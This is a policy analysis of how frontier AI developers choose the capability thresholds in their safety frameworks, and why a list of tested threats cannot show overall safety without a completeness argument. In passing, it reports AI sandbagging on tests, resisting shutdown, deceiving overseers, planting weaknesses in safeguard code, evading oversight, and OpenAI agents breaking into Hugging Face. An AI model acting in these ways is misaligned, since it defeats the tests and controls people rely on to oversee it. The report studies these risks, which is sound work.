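# Capability-Threshold Lists in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks and the Problem of Completeness

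## How a list of threats is used to judge an AI model safe

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable AI models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Their details differ considerably, but each names a handful of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and commits the developer to test for them. If the tests find none of these at a dangerous level, the developer has grounds for calling the model acceptably safe. Those grounds are weaker if the list omits a serious threat, because that threat may go untested. The problem of completeness is how a developer can justify believing that the list omits no serious threat.

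METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish one, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025. The policies were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

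### Thresholds and the threats behind them

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability at which extra safeguards become necessary. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the underlying form: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will hold back release or even further development until they are. In the paper's worked example, the capability is coaching a malicious amateur through making and releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The amateur has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, no deep expertise, and, with the model's help, a chance of success of, say, more than 10%. The developer may deploy such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice from it. The developer must also store the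 model's weights, the learned numbers that constitute it, so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. Neither requirement applies to models below the threshold, which is much of the scheme's appeal.

Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold requires testing it. The decisive experiment would be to give amateurs a model and a laboratory and see whether they produced a weapon, but nobody runs it because it would be too dangerous. Testers commonly give the model easier tasks instead, such as biology and chemistry questions, and reason that a model that fails at these would also fail at advising on weapons. Poor performance therefore supports an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe in this respect because it lacks the capability to cause the harm.

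*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) breaks such arguments into steps. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, works out strategies for causing the harm. It designs proxy tasks that a model would have to manage to carry out those strategies, and shows that the model fails them even after training aimed at making it succeed. The last step is to claim that the red team finds strategies about as well as real attackers would. Clymer and colleagues concede that this claim could be hard to justify, since a red team is unlikely to think of everything.

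Each threshold is based on a threat model, which describes a path by which an AI model could lead to a harm, including who or what acts, with which capability, and to what effect. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds its threat models for cyberattack from an actor, a method and a target. In one of them, a technically literate non-expert uses a model to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the policy for Google DeepMind's models, derives its thresholds in a similar way. Google analyses "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and sets the threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. Developers group such paths into tracked categories, such as cyberattack. They design tests for the paths they have identified, so a path that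 nobody foresaw has no test designed for it.

Some frameworks also call for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. In the version that Clymer and colleagues adapted for AI, the developer argues that the probability of catastrophe over a fixed period of deployment is below a set limit (their example is 0.1%). Google asks for a safety case when a model reaches one of its Critical Capability Levels. It does not ask for one when a model reaches no threshold, and the reasons for clearing such a model are usually left implicit. Goemans and colleagues wrote their template to make those reasons explicit.

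### Two ways of looking for danger

Engineers have long had two ways of identifying threats to a system. One is to go part by part. For a steam boiler, an engineer lists the relief valve, gauge, burner control and feed pump, asks how each could fail, and works out what would follow. This is called failure modes and effects analysis. It is an example of bottom-up enumeration, which means building a risk assessment by naming individual threats and assessing each one.

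The other way, top-down decomposition, starts from the outcomes to be prevented and divides up all the ways they could come about. When a boiler bursts, for example, the pressure inside is either above its normal working level or not, and if it is not, the vessel must have been too weak for ordinary use. These two cases cover every possible burst. The engineer then divides each case again, asking for instance what could weaken the steel, and ends up with a branching diagram called a fault tree.

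An engineer could check every part of the boiler without a mistake and still miss corrosion from badly treated water, because the water is not a part. The fault tree has a branch where corrosion belongs, even before anyone has thought of it, but that branch alone doesn't provide an estimate of the risk. Someone still has to fill it in, and the lower branches are usually lists again, limited to whatever the engineer could think of.

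AI safety cases have the same limit. Goemans and colleagues list threat models for familiar cyberattacks, but they first divide all cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Since "novel" means "not conventional", every attack belongs to one group or the other, and they note that this step needs no evidence. The novel attacks form a residual category, which covers every threat not named elsewhere. This category makes the division complete, but the developer cannot write tests for it. For these attacks, they propose monitoring after release, a duty to revise the safety case when something new turns up, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. They also admit that the harm could occur faster than the monitors can react.

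### The argument in three steps

Stripped down, the judgement that a model is safe because it clears a list has this form:

1. Each listed threat poses an acceptable risk.
2. No significant threat is missing from the list.
3. Therefore the overall risk is acceptable.

Google's rule for accepting risk is an example of this argument. If a model reaches none of the thresholds, Google accepts the risk of deploying it and of developing it further. Its reason is that such a model shouldn't be capable enough to play a substantial part in any scenario of significant or severe risk. The tests directly support this reasoning for the scenarios Google has modelled, but extending it to severe scenarios in general requires the second premise. Google does not claim that its list is closed, and it commits to keep assessing whether other risk domains exist and to update its approach. Still, it judges a model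 against the present list, without the risks that later updates might add.

Nearly all the testing addresses the first premise, but the conclusion also depends on the second, that the list is complete. Two models could have identical results on every listed item, while one of them could also cause a catastrophe by an unlisted route. The first premise would be true of both models and the conclusion of only one, so no amount of evidence for the first premise could distinguish them. A clean result also means little by itself, because removing entries from the list makes the first premise easier to establish. A developer with an empty list would satisfy it without running any tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), frontier frameworks aim to be risk management tools "for specified risks". To draw a conclusion about risk as a whole, a developer also needs a completeness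 argument, meaning reasons to believe that the list omits no significant threat.

The word "significant" matters here. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that MIT's AI Risk Repository brings together more than 1,700 risks from the literature. No framework tracks nearly that many, but the gap proves little, since a framework aimed at catastrophe can leave out risks that fall well short of one. The second premise requires that the developer correctly separated significant risks from lesser ones and overlooked no significant risk.

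### What the unlisted threats add

The same point can be put as arithmetic. Take a catastrophe to be any event above a fixed severity, for example thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, the scale that Clymer and colleagues have in mind. Let p₁ to pₙ be the probabilities that each of n listed threats brings one about while the model is deployed, and let u be the probability that some unlisted threat does. Then:

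P(catastrophe) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ + u

The inequality holds however the threats are related. If two of them could occur together, the sum counts the overlap twice, which can make it too high but never too low.

Suppose a developer tolerates a 1% chance of catastrophe. It lists five threats and has good evidence that each contributes at most 0.1%, so together they contribute at most 0.5%. If nothing is known about u, the risk from unlisted threats, the developer cannot put an upper limit on the total. It can say that the model meets the tolerance if u is at most 0.5%, but not that the model does meet it. If someone then gives good reasons to think u is at most 0.3%, the total is at most 0.8% and the model meets the tolerance, although the estimates for the five listed threats have not changed.

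Further work on the listed threats cannot make up for not knowing how large u is. Even if better safeguards reduced all five listed risks to zero, the total risk would still have no known upper bound. The total is at least u, so an unlisted risk of 2% would exceed the tolerance however small the listed risks were. A completeness argument is a reason to think that u is small, and it needs evidence separate from the evidence about the listed threats.

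The sum also shows a smaller gap in the three steps. Five threats at 0.9% each would all fall under a 1% limit if the developer judged them one at a time, but together they come to as much as 4.5%, or about 4.4% if they are independent. Goemans and colleagues include both problems in a single claim in their template, that the breakdown of overall risk is adequate. This means that the developer has identified all major risk domains and that risks acceptable one by one are still acceptable in aggregate. They place the claim outside the template's scope and expect developers to rely on third parties, including governments, to support it.

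Frameworks seldom supply figures to put into the formula. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks and gave every one less than 25% for defining how much risk the company will tolerate. The frameworks often use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" instead of measurable conditions. Goemans and colleagues deliberately use a qualitative limit because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. That is a fair reason for not publishing a sum, but the inequality still applies, because a developer that calls the total acceptable has assumed that u is small, whether or not it gives a number for u.

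### Three ways to leave something out

A list of threats can miss a risk by omitting a category, a threat model within a listed category, or a setting. Each omission requires a different fix.

A missing category is a whole risk area that the framework does not track. In METR's comparison of December 2025, Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Magic, which builds coding models, also tracked automated AI research and autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself across servers and keep itself running. Either those extra areas can lead to catastrophe and Meta's list was incomplete, or they cannot and Magic was preparing to test for something it could have ignored. Comparing lists exposes a missing category fairly easily if at least one developer has thought of it, but cannot reveal one that every developer has missed.

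A missing threat model is harder to see, because its category is on the list and has tests, which the model may well pass. Goemans and colleagues, for example, built the cyber template around models that raise the skill of human attackers. They left to later research how AI could make attacks larger or more frequent, and the possibility of AI systems that attack without a human behind them. A developer that followed only the template could show that a model gives an amateur no useful help in attacking a power grid, but learn little about what the model would do acting by itself. Missing threat models are also harder to identify because governments do not always disclose the attack methods they know of.

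Goemans and colleagues offer a partial answer to the problem of completeness. They propose that developers test at least the easiest paths to harm, because a model that fails at those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This works as long as tasks that are harder for people are also harder for models. Otherwise, a model could fail at the paths that are easiest for people and still succeed at one that nobody thought to test.

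If a list omits the setting, an assessment can have the right category and threat model but cover the wrong stage of a model's life. A developer that tests shortly before public release learns little in time about harm during training, or during the weeks when its own staff already use the model. Feakins and colleagues object that much of the writing on AI safety cases covers deployment but little of development. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a Critical threshold, whatever the plans for release. Google's policy is narrower for misuse. Once a model reaches a misuse threshold, the policy requires an assessment of deployment safeguards before external deployment, but not before internal use or further development, although its security provisions apply to all three. Google's reason is that background checks and access restrictions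 already deal with misuse by insiders. An exclusion with a stated reason is better than silence because outsiders can check the reason. However, Google's reason would not cover a model that did harm during training with no insider involved.

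## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind list, and how they choose

Google DeepMind names four risk domains, OpenAI three tracked categories, and Anthropic four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. All three have revised their lists since first publishing them. The table shows the threats for which each version set a capability threshold. "AI R&D" means research and development that improves AI itself.

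| Version | Date | Threats with a capability threshold | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | September 2023 | Catastrophic misuse, including CBRN weapons; autonomous replication and adaptation | Safeguards grouped into "AI Safety Levels" |
| Anthropic 2.0 | October 2024 | CBRN weapons; AI R&D | Autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint that prompts more testing |
| Anthropic 2.1 and 2.2 | March and May 2025 | CBRN weapons; AI R&D | New CBRN threshold for help to state programmes; AI R&D split into two levels |
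| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.4 | February to July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated R&D | Complete rewrite, then four smaller revisions |
| OpenAI beta | December 2023 | Cybersecurity; CBRN weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Four levels, from Low to Critical |
| OpenAI 2 | April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Two levels, High and Critical; five Research Categories |
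| Google DeepMind 1.0 | May 2024 | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; AI R&D | |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | February 2025 | CBRN weapons; cyber; AI R&D; deceptive alignment | |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | September 2025 | CBRN weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI R&D; misalignment | Misalignment exploratory |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | April 2026 | CBRN weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI R&D and misalignment | Lower tier of Tracked Capability Levels; manipulation still exploratory |

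OpenAI's text is the oldest of the three now in use, and the company is rewriting it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the rewrite in August, a month after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No new version appears to have come out by mid-November 2026, and OpenAI still uses the 2025 thresholds. In September it rated its model Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model qualifies because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In November OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting such flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical'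 cybersecurity rating*. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

Some of OpenAI's procedures have since changed. Its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes new safety cases and a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and again before public release. These reviews add points at which OpenAI assesses a model, but they don't add threats to the list.

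### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has the most explicit rule of selection. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability becomes a tracked category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI leads to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: testers can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
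3. Severe: a plausible threat model ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could achieve the outcome at that scale, with those actors or at that cost, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

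A risk has to meet all five criteria, so severity alone does not put it on the list. A capability that nobody can test for fails on measurability. A harm that builds slowly and that people could still remedy fails the last criterion, even if it would eventually be very large.

OpenAI tracked nuclear and radiological threats in its 2023 framework but took them off the tracked list in 2025. It explained that much of the expertise needed to make a working weapon is classified, that a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the matter outside a classified setting. It did not remove them because it thought the harm would be small, and it still trains its models to refuse help with such weapons and tests whether they refuse. OpenAI also tracked persuasion in 2023 but later removed it from the framework altogether, judging that it did not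 fit the criteria.

Capabilities that miss the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm can become Research Categories. OpenAI named five of them in 2025:

- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack, without human direction.
- Sandbagging means performing differently in a safety test than in real use, so that the test misleads.
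- Autonomous replication and adaptation includes resisting shutdown and acquiring resources, as well as self-copying.
- Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers and planting weaknesses in the code that is supposed to restrain the model.
- Nuclear and radiological capabilities are those that would help someone build or obtain such weapons.

Some of these are on the research list because the threat models are too immature for rigorous measurement. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards are there because, although they may do no direct harm, they could defeat the tests and protections that OpenAI relies on for its tracked categories.

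OpenAI promises less for a Research Category than for a tracked one. It measures tracked capabilities at every deployment the framework covers and must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. For Research Categories, it promises to develop threat models, improve measurement methods and publish summaries where feasible. It also lists "potential" responses, such as replacing a model's measured score with a cautious upper estimate of its real ability if the model could sandbag.

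OpenAI says little about risks outside both groups. It believes that only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm. It looks for these capabilities through what it calls a holistic risk assessment, which draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on academics, domain experts, industry bodies and the US government. If the assessment finds a real risk of severe harm, OpenAI "may decide" to monitor it under one of the two groups, but is not required to. It reviews the tracked categories periodically and whenever it learns something significant. Its other safety policies cover less severe harms.

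### From a harm to a test

Readers can trace OpenAI's entry for biological weapons from a feared harm to the questions that testers ask a model. The harm is mass death on the scale given in the third criterion. In the threat model behind OpenAI's High threshold, terrorists without state backing use a known biological agent, and AI supplies expertise they would otherwise lack. OpenAI worries that such attacks would become more likely and more frequent.

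The threshold expresses the threat model as a capability. A model reaches High if it gives "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI judges this help counterfactually, by comparing what novices could do with the model to what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found in 2021 stays below the threshold.

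OpenAI then tests the model on five stages of making and using a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Domain experts wrote the tests, which include questions on troubleshooting the laboratory processes. Other tests measure whether the model can use relevant tools by itself, for example to order precursor materials over the internet. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use a version that almost never refuses, on its most capable settings and with the best supporting software they have. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people may later find better ways to draw them out.

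Most of this testing is automated, and OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached the threshold. If a model scores below them, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, may conclude that the model does not have High capability and recommend no further action. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or questioning by outside experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A model that reaches High needs security controls for its weights and safeguards against misuse before release.

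OpenAI narrows its description in steps, from severe harm from biology, to attacks by novices with known agents, to a set of answers and actions that it can score. A second threshold, Critical, covers an expert who uses a model to develop a highly dangerous new agent, and a model that can make a regulated or novel agent without human intervention. Neither threshold covers an expert who uses a model only as an adviser on a known agent, presumably because the expert could do the work without AI and the threat would not be net new.

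OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons in one category and builds safeguards against both. It prioritizes biological evaluations because biological attacks could be more severe, and it uses their results as the indicator for the whole category.

### Google DeepMind's main foreseeable paths

Google describes a process rather than a checklist like OpenAI's. It considers a wide range of risks and judges which could be significant or severe, using sources that include internal lists of risks, outside research, and the capabilities and tendencies of its models. It picked the domains where "early research" suggested that significant or severe risks "may be most likely to arise from future models". Google therefore considers how likely risks are to arise, whereas on likelihood OpenAI's criteria require only a plausible path to harm.

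Within each domain, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets a Critical Capability Level at the minimal set of capabilities each path requires. A minimal set is useful because a model without it cannot complete the path, whatever else it can do. That reasoning holds only for the paths Google analysed, which exclude foreseeable ones it considers minor.

Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model reaches the CBRN level if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help, "in reference scenarios", to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Additional harm means harm beyond what the same actors would cause without generative AI. The framework does not set out the reference scenarios. The cyber level requires enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on the same scale. Because both thresholds include harm, testers have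 to judge what the model can do and what would probably follow. OpenAI's High threshold for biology describes the help a model gives, and a separate column lists the resulting harm.

AI research poses a less direct risk. Google calls it a "cross-cutting risk factor" because faster progress could make misuse, misalignment and wider social disruption harder to manage. A model reaches the lower of two levels if Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates. It reaches the higher level if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google uses its own rate of progress as evidence for both levels. It does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into automating AI research than it does. In other domains, it assumes that outsiders might work harder than its testers to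 draw out a dangerous capability.

In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, a lower tier for harm that would be "significant" but not severe. The framework doesn't quantify either term. There are two levels so far. A model reaches the one for CBRN weapons when its help to actors with low to medium resources creates a material risk of attacks that could do significant harm. The other covers stealth and situational awareness (a model's ability to discover and use relevant facts about its own deployment). A model reaches this level when it is good enough at both, and at getting around basic oversight, that Google "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control. Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company. It may add levels for other risks, but cyber and manipulation have none yet.

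Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the Critical levels to flag models that may reach a Critical level before their next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the Critical level and draws up a response plan. These thresholds guard against fast progress in domains that Google already tracks.

Google relies on its wider safety practices for risks outside the four domains. It will review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. A review can change the domains as well as the thresholds. Google considers the manipulation entry provisional and expects that research could change it substantially.

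### The risks Anthropic prioritizes

Anthropic is the most direct of the three about the limits of its policy. It describes version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as "not designed to be comprehensive" and focused on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most". The first phrase explains why Anthropic covers some legal duties, such as those under California's Senate Bill 53, in separate documents. It is not an admission that Anthropic knows of catastrophic threats missing from the list. As the second phrase indicates, Anthropic includes risks because it prioritizes them, but the policy contains no general test for deciding which risks to prioritize.

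The policy leaves that explanation to Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report must state the criteria Anthropic used to choose which catastrophic risks to assess. It must cover at least the threat models in the policy and assess overall risk, so it can go beyond the four thresholds. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the case on misalignment consists of eight claims, one of them headed "Threat modeling is sufficient". Judging by its heading, this claim is about completeness, but only for a single threat model, not the whole list.

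Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. This is a higher bar than OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths. Anthropic acknowledges that other risks matter and addresses them through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

The four thresholds are these:

- In the entry for known weapons, an AI system significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
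- In the entry for novel weapons, a system can stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The weapons in question could cause events as bad as COVID-19 or worse.
- The misalignment entry concerns systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. They reach the threshold if they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly more likely.
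- The entry for automated R&D covers systems that fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. Its broad wording takes in energy, robotics and weapons development, although Anthropic evaluates only AI research for now.

Version 3 also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces this commitment to the first version, under which Anthropic would have paused if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic still promises to delay development in certain cases, for example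 when it is about to develop a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

Automated R&D has been the hardest entry to define. Anthropic revised it in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Before these revisions, the company was already finding it increasingly hard to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed the older threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that such judgements had become more subjective than it would like.

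The current definition can be met in two ways. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the rate it would have seen without significant help from AI. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to still faster progress. Because the second way depends on the pace of a whole line of research, no single model has to show the capability in a test.

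Anthropic took the second route in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November for Anthropic's planned share offering, in which the company reports that it has met the threshold. Anthropic based this conclusion on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had shown. A day earlier, its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's progress.

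That pace is hard to measure even in hindsight. According to Zinner, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the figures in Anthropic's August report. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Version 3.4 was still in force when Zinner wrote, but it may soon be replaced. Anthropic is considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, a UA.News article that relays a TechCrunch report.

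### Where the lists agree and differ

All three lists cover biological and chemical weapons and the automation of AI research. Automation differs from the other entries because faster research does not itself injure anyone; the developers fear what it could lead to. Anthropic warns that it could make every threat on its list "(and more)" develop very quickly, and OpenAI warns that new risks could appear faster than its present oversight can identify them. The entry therefore partly concerns threats that the lists do not name.

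The three companies also set different thresholds for AI research. OpenAI's Critical threshold is met if an AI agent surpasses human research scientists, or if, for several months, each generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, and Google's is a "substantial" acceleration. A developer could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold well before OpenAI's.

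The three companies agree on biological weapons, but here too they differ in how they decide whether a model adds to the danger. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, and Google compares it with a world that has no generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A model that only matches those 2023 models would add nothing by Anthropic's standard but could still add something by the other two.

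The current lists differ most on cyberattack. OpenAI tracks it at two levels and Google has a Critical Capability Level for it, but Anthropic's policy has no threshold that a model would cross through its ability to attack computer systems alone. Anthropic can still discuss cyberattack in a Risk Report, since the policy's four thresholds are only a minimum, and can restrict it under its usage policy.

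Nuclear and radiological weapons have a different status in each framework. Google includes them in its CBRN entry. OpenAI has moved them to its research list. Anthropic's thresholds were labelled CBRN in versions 2.0 to 2.2, but version 3.4 names only chemical and biological weapons. The changelog does not mention this difference and refers readers to a separate announcement for the reasoning behind the rewrite. Anthropic's entry for automated R&D includes weapons development among its fields, but it covers replacing or speeding up large research teams, not helping a small group build a bomb.

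Only Google sets a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and additional severe harm would reasonably result. OpenAI deals with political persuasion through its product usage rules. Anthropic mentions manipulation when discussing misaligned AI. It wants evidence that a model does not tend to deceive or manipulate its users, which is a separate concern from people using the model to manipulate others.

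Anthropic has a separate threshold for misalignment, and Google covers it with the Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness. OpenAI has no tracked category for misalignment, but it requires safeguards against it before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches High in cybersecurity. Several of OpenAI's Research Categories also concern abilities that a misaligned model would use.

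The first frameworks from all three developers included a threshold for autonomous replication. Anthropic listed it separately, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind placed it under autonomy. None of the current lists includes one. Anthropic concluded in 2024 that replication at the level it had first considered would not require stronger safeguards. OpenAI decided in 2025 that its threat models for replication were not yet mature enough for a tracked category, but it may move replication back to the tracked list as its research develops.

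## The case for a short list of measurable threats

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep their lists short on purpose. OpenAI promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" when it announced its current thresholds in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The fullest defence of this choice is *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum argues that frameworks are most useful for risks with four features, which closely match OpenAI's requirements that a risk be plausible, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

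None of the Forum's reasons for a short list corresponds to OpenAI's remaining criterion, measurability. A developer could therefore accept those reasons and still list threats that it cannot yet test for.

### Commitments need testable triggers

The argument for measurability starts from what makes a promise binding:

1. A commitment to act when a model becomes dangerous binds the developer only if people can tell when that has happened.
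2. Telling whether a model has a dangerous capability requires a test.
3. Therefore, a framework meant to bind its developer should list only capabilities that someone can test for.

If a developer promises to stop work when a model "could destabilise society", its staff could argue for months about whether a model meets that description, while commercial pressure favours the people who think it doesn't. A score on a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions leaves less to argue about. The Frontier Model Forum adds that concrete triggers help developers avoid both paying for safeguards too early and introducing them too late. As quoted by METR, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also requires developers that sign it to define "measurable" risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

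OpenAI's Astra is a good example. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that if a model reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. When it judged in September 2026 that Astra had reached the threshold, OpenAI said the model required stronger safeguards. These measures can be expensive. Constantin reported in August, as Astra approached the threshold, that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI could probably have put off such measures more easily if its promise had been vaguer.

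A commitment needs both a testable trigger and a statement of what the developer will do when a model reaches it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, considers the framework's structure more sensible than before, but objects that the sections on safeguards don't say how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major actions like pausing development. A developer may also be tempted not to admit that a model has reached a clear trigger if the consequences are burdensome. According to GovAI, Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting its policy in 2026.

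The argument also doesn't show that a framework should contain only capability thresholds, though it does give developers a reason to make those thresholds testable. For example, a developer could promise that before each major release, outside experts will spend a month looking for dangers that are not on its list, and that it will publish what they find. Anyone could check whether the search took place, even though nobody has a test for an unknown danger.

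### Spending scarce effort where it matters most

The argument from priority doesn't depend on measurability:

1. Expert time and testing effort are scarce.
2. They prevent the most harm when developers spend them on the threats with the greatest expected harm, meaning the probability of a harm multiplied by its size.
3. Therefore, developers should concentrate on those few threats.

The Frontier Model Forum points out that nuclear energy, finance and national security all separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in economic damage. AI developers have a particular need to set priorities. A nuclear plant has a clearly defined use, but people can use a frontier model for almost anything, and no developer could examine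 every use in depth.

The second premise needs a small correction. Effort should go where it would prevent the most harm, and effort spent on a large threat may prevent little. Testing for a threat achieves almost nothing if no useful test exists, which is a legitimate reason to spend a testing budget elsewhere. But the developer could still fund research on the threat, or safeguards that don't depend on a test result.

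The case for a short list is stronger if a few severe threats account for most of the catastrophic risk, because a developer then loses little by leaving out the rest. OpenAI believes that only a limited number of capabilities could pose new severe risks, and the Forum sees a consensus forming around CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattack and dangerous autonomous behaviour. Both views lend some support to the idea that risk is concentrated in this way, but neither OpenAI nor the Forum estimates what share of the total these threats represent. The consensus is also weaker evidence than several independent judgements would be, because developers borrow from one another. OpenAI, for instance, says that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria.

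Even if the claim is true, it may stop being true once the developer acts on it. Suppose a model would pose a 10% risk of catastrophe without safeguards, with 9 percentage points coming from listed threats and 1 from everything else. Safeguards then cut the listed risk by 90%, to 0.9%. The developer was right to start there, since the same proportional cut to the unlisted risk would have removed only 0.9 points instead of 8.1. But the total risk is still 1.9%, and more than half of it now comes from unlisted threats. The original list therefore becomes a worse guide to where the developer should work next as the safeguards succeed.

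A related argument is that a longer list can make a developer's testing worse, because each extra entry takes effort away from the others, and an entry that gets too little effort becomes a formality. OpenAI makes a mild version of this argument when it explains that it set a high bar for severity so that the worst risks would receive attention "commensurate with their magnitude". With 1,000 days of expert time, a developer could spend 200 days on each of five threats. If it divided the same time equally among the 1,700 or so risks in MIT's repository, each would get a little over half a day, which is too little to design a serious test. An open-ended entry for "any other catastrophic risk" could also become a formality if staff wrote "none identified" before every release.

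This is a good argument against giving every threat equal effort, but a developer with a longer list could screen many threats briefly and study a few closely. OpenAI, with its Research Categories, and Google, with its Tracked Capability Levels, already give some threats lighter treatment than others. The Forum's report cites no case in which a longer list led to worse testing, so how much a longer list would harm testing remains a matter of judgement.

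### Other policies and later revisions

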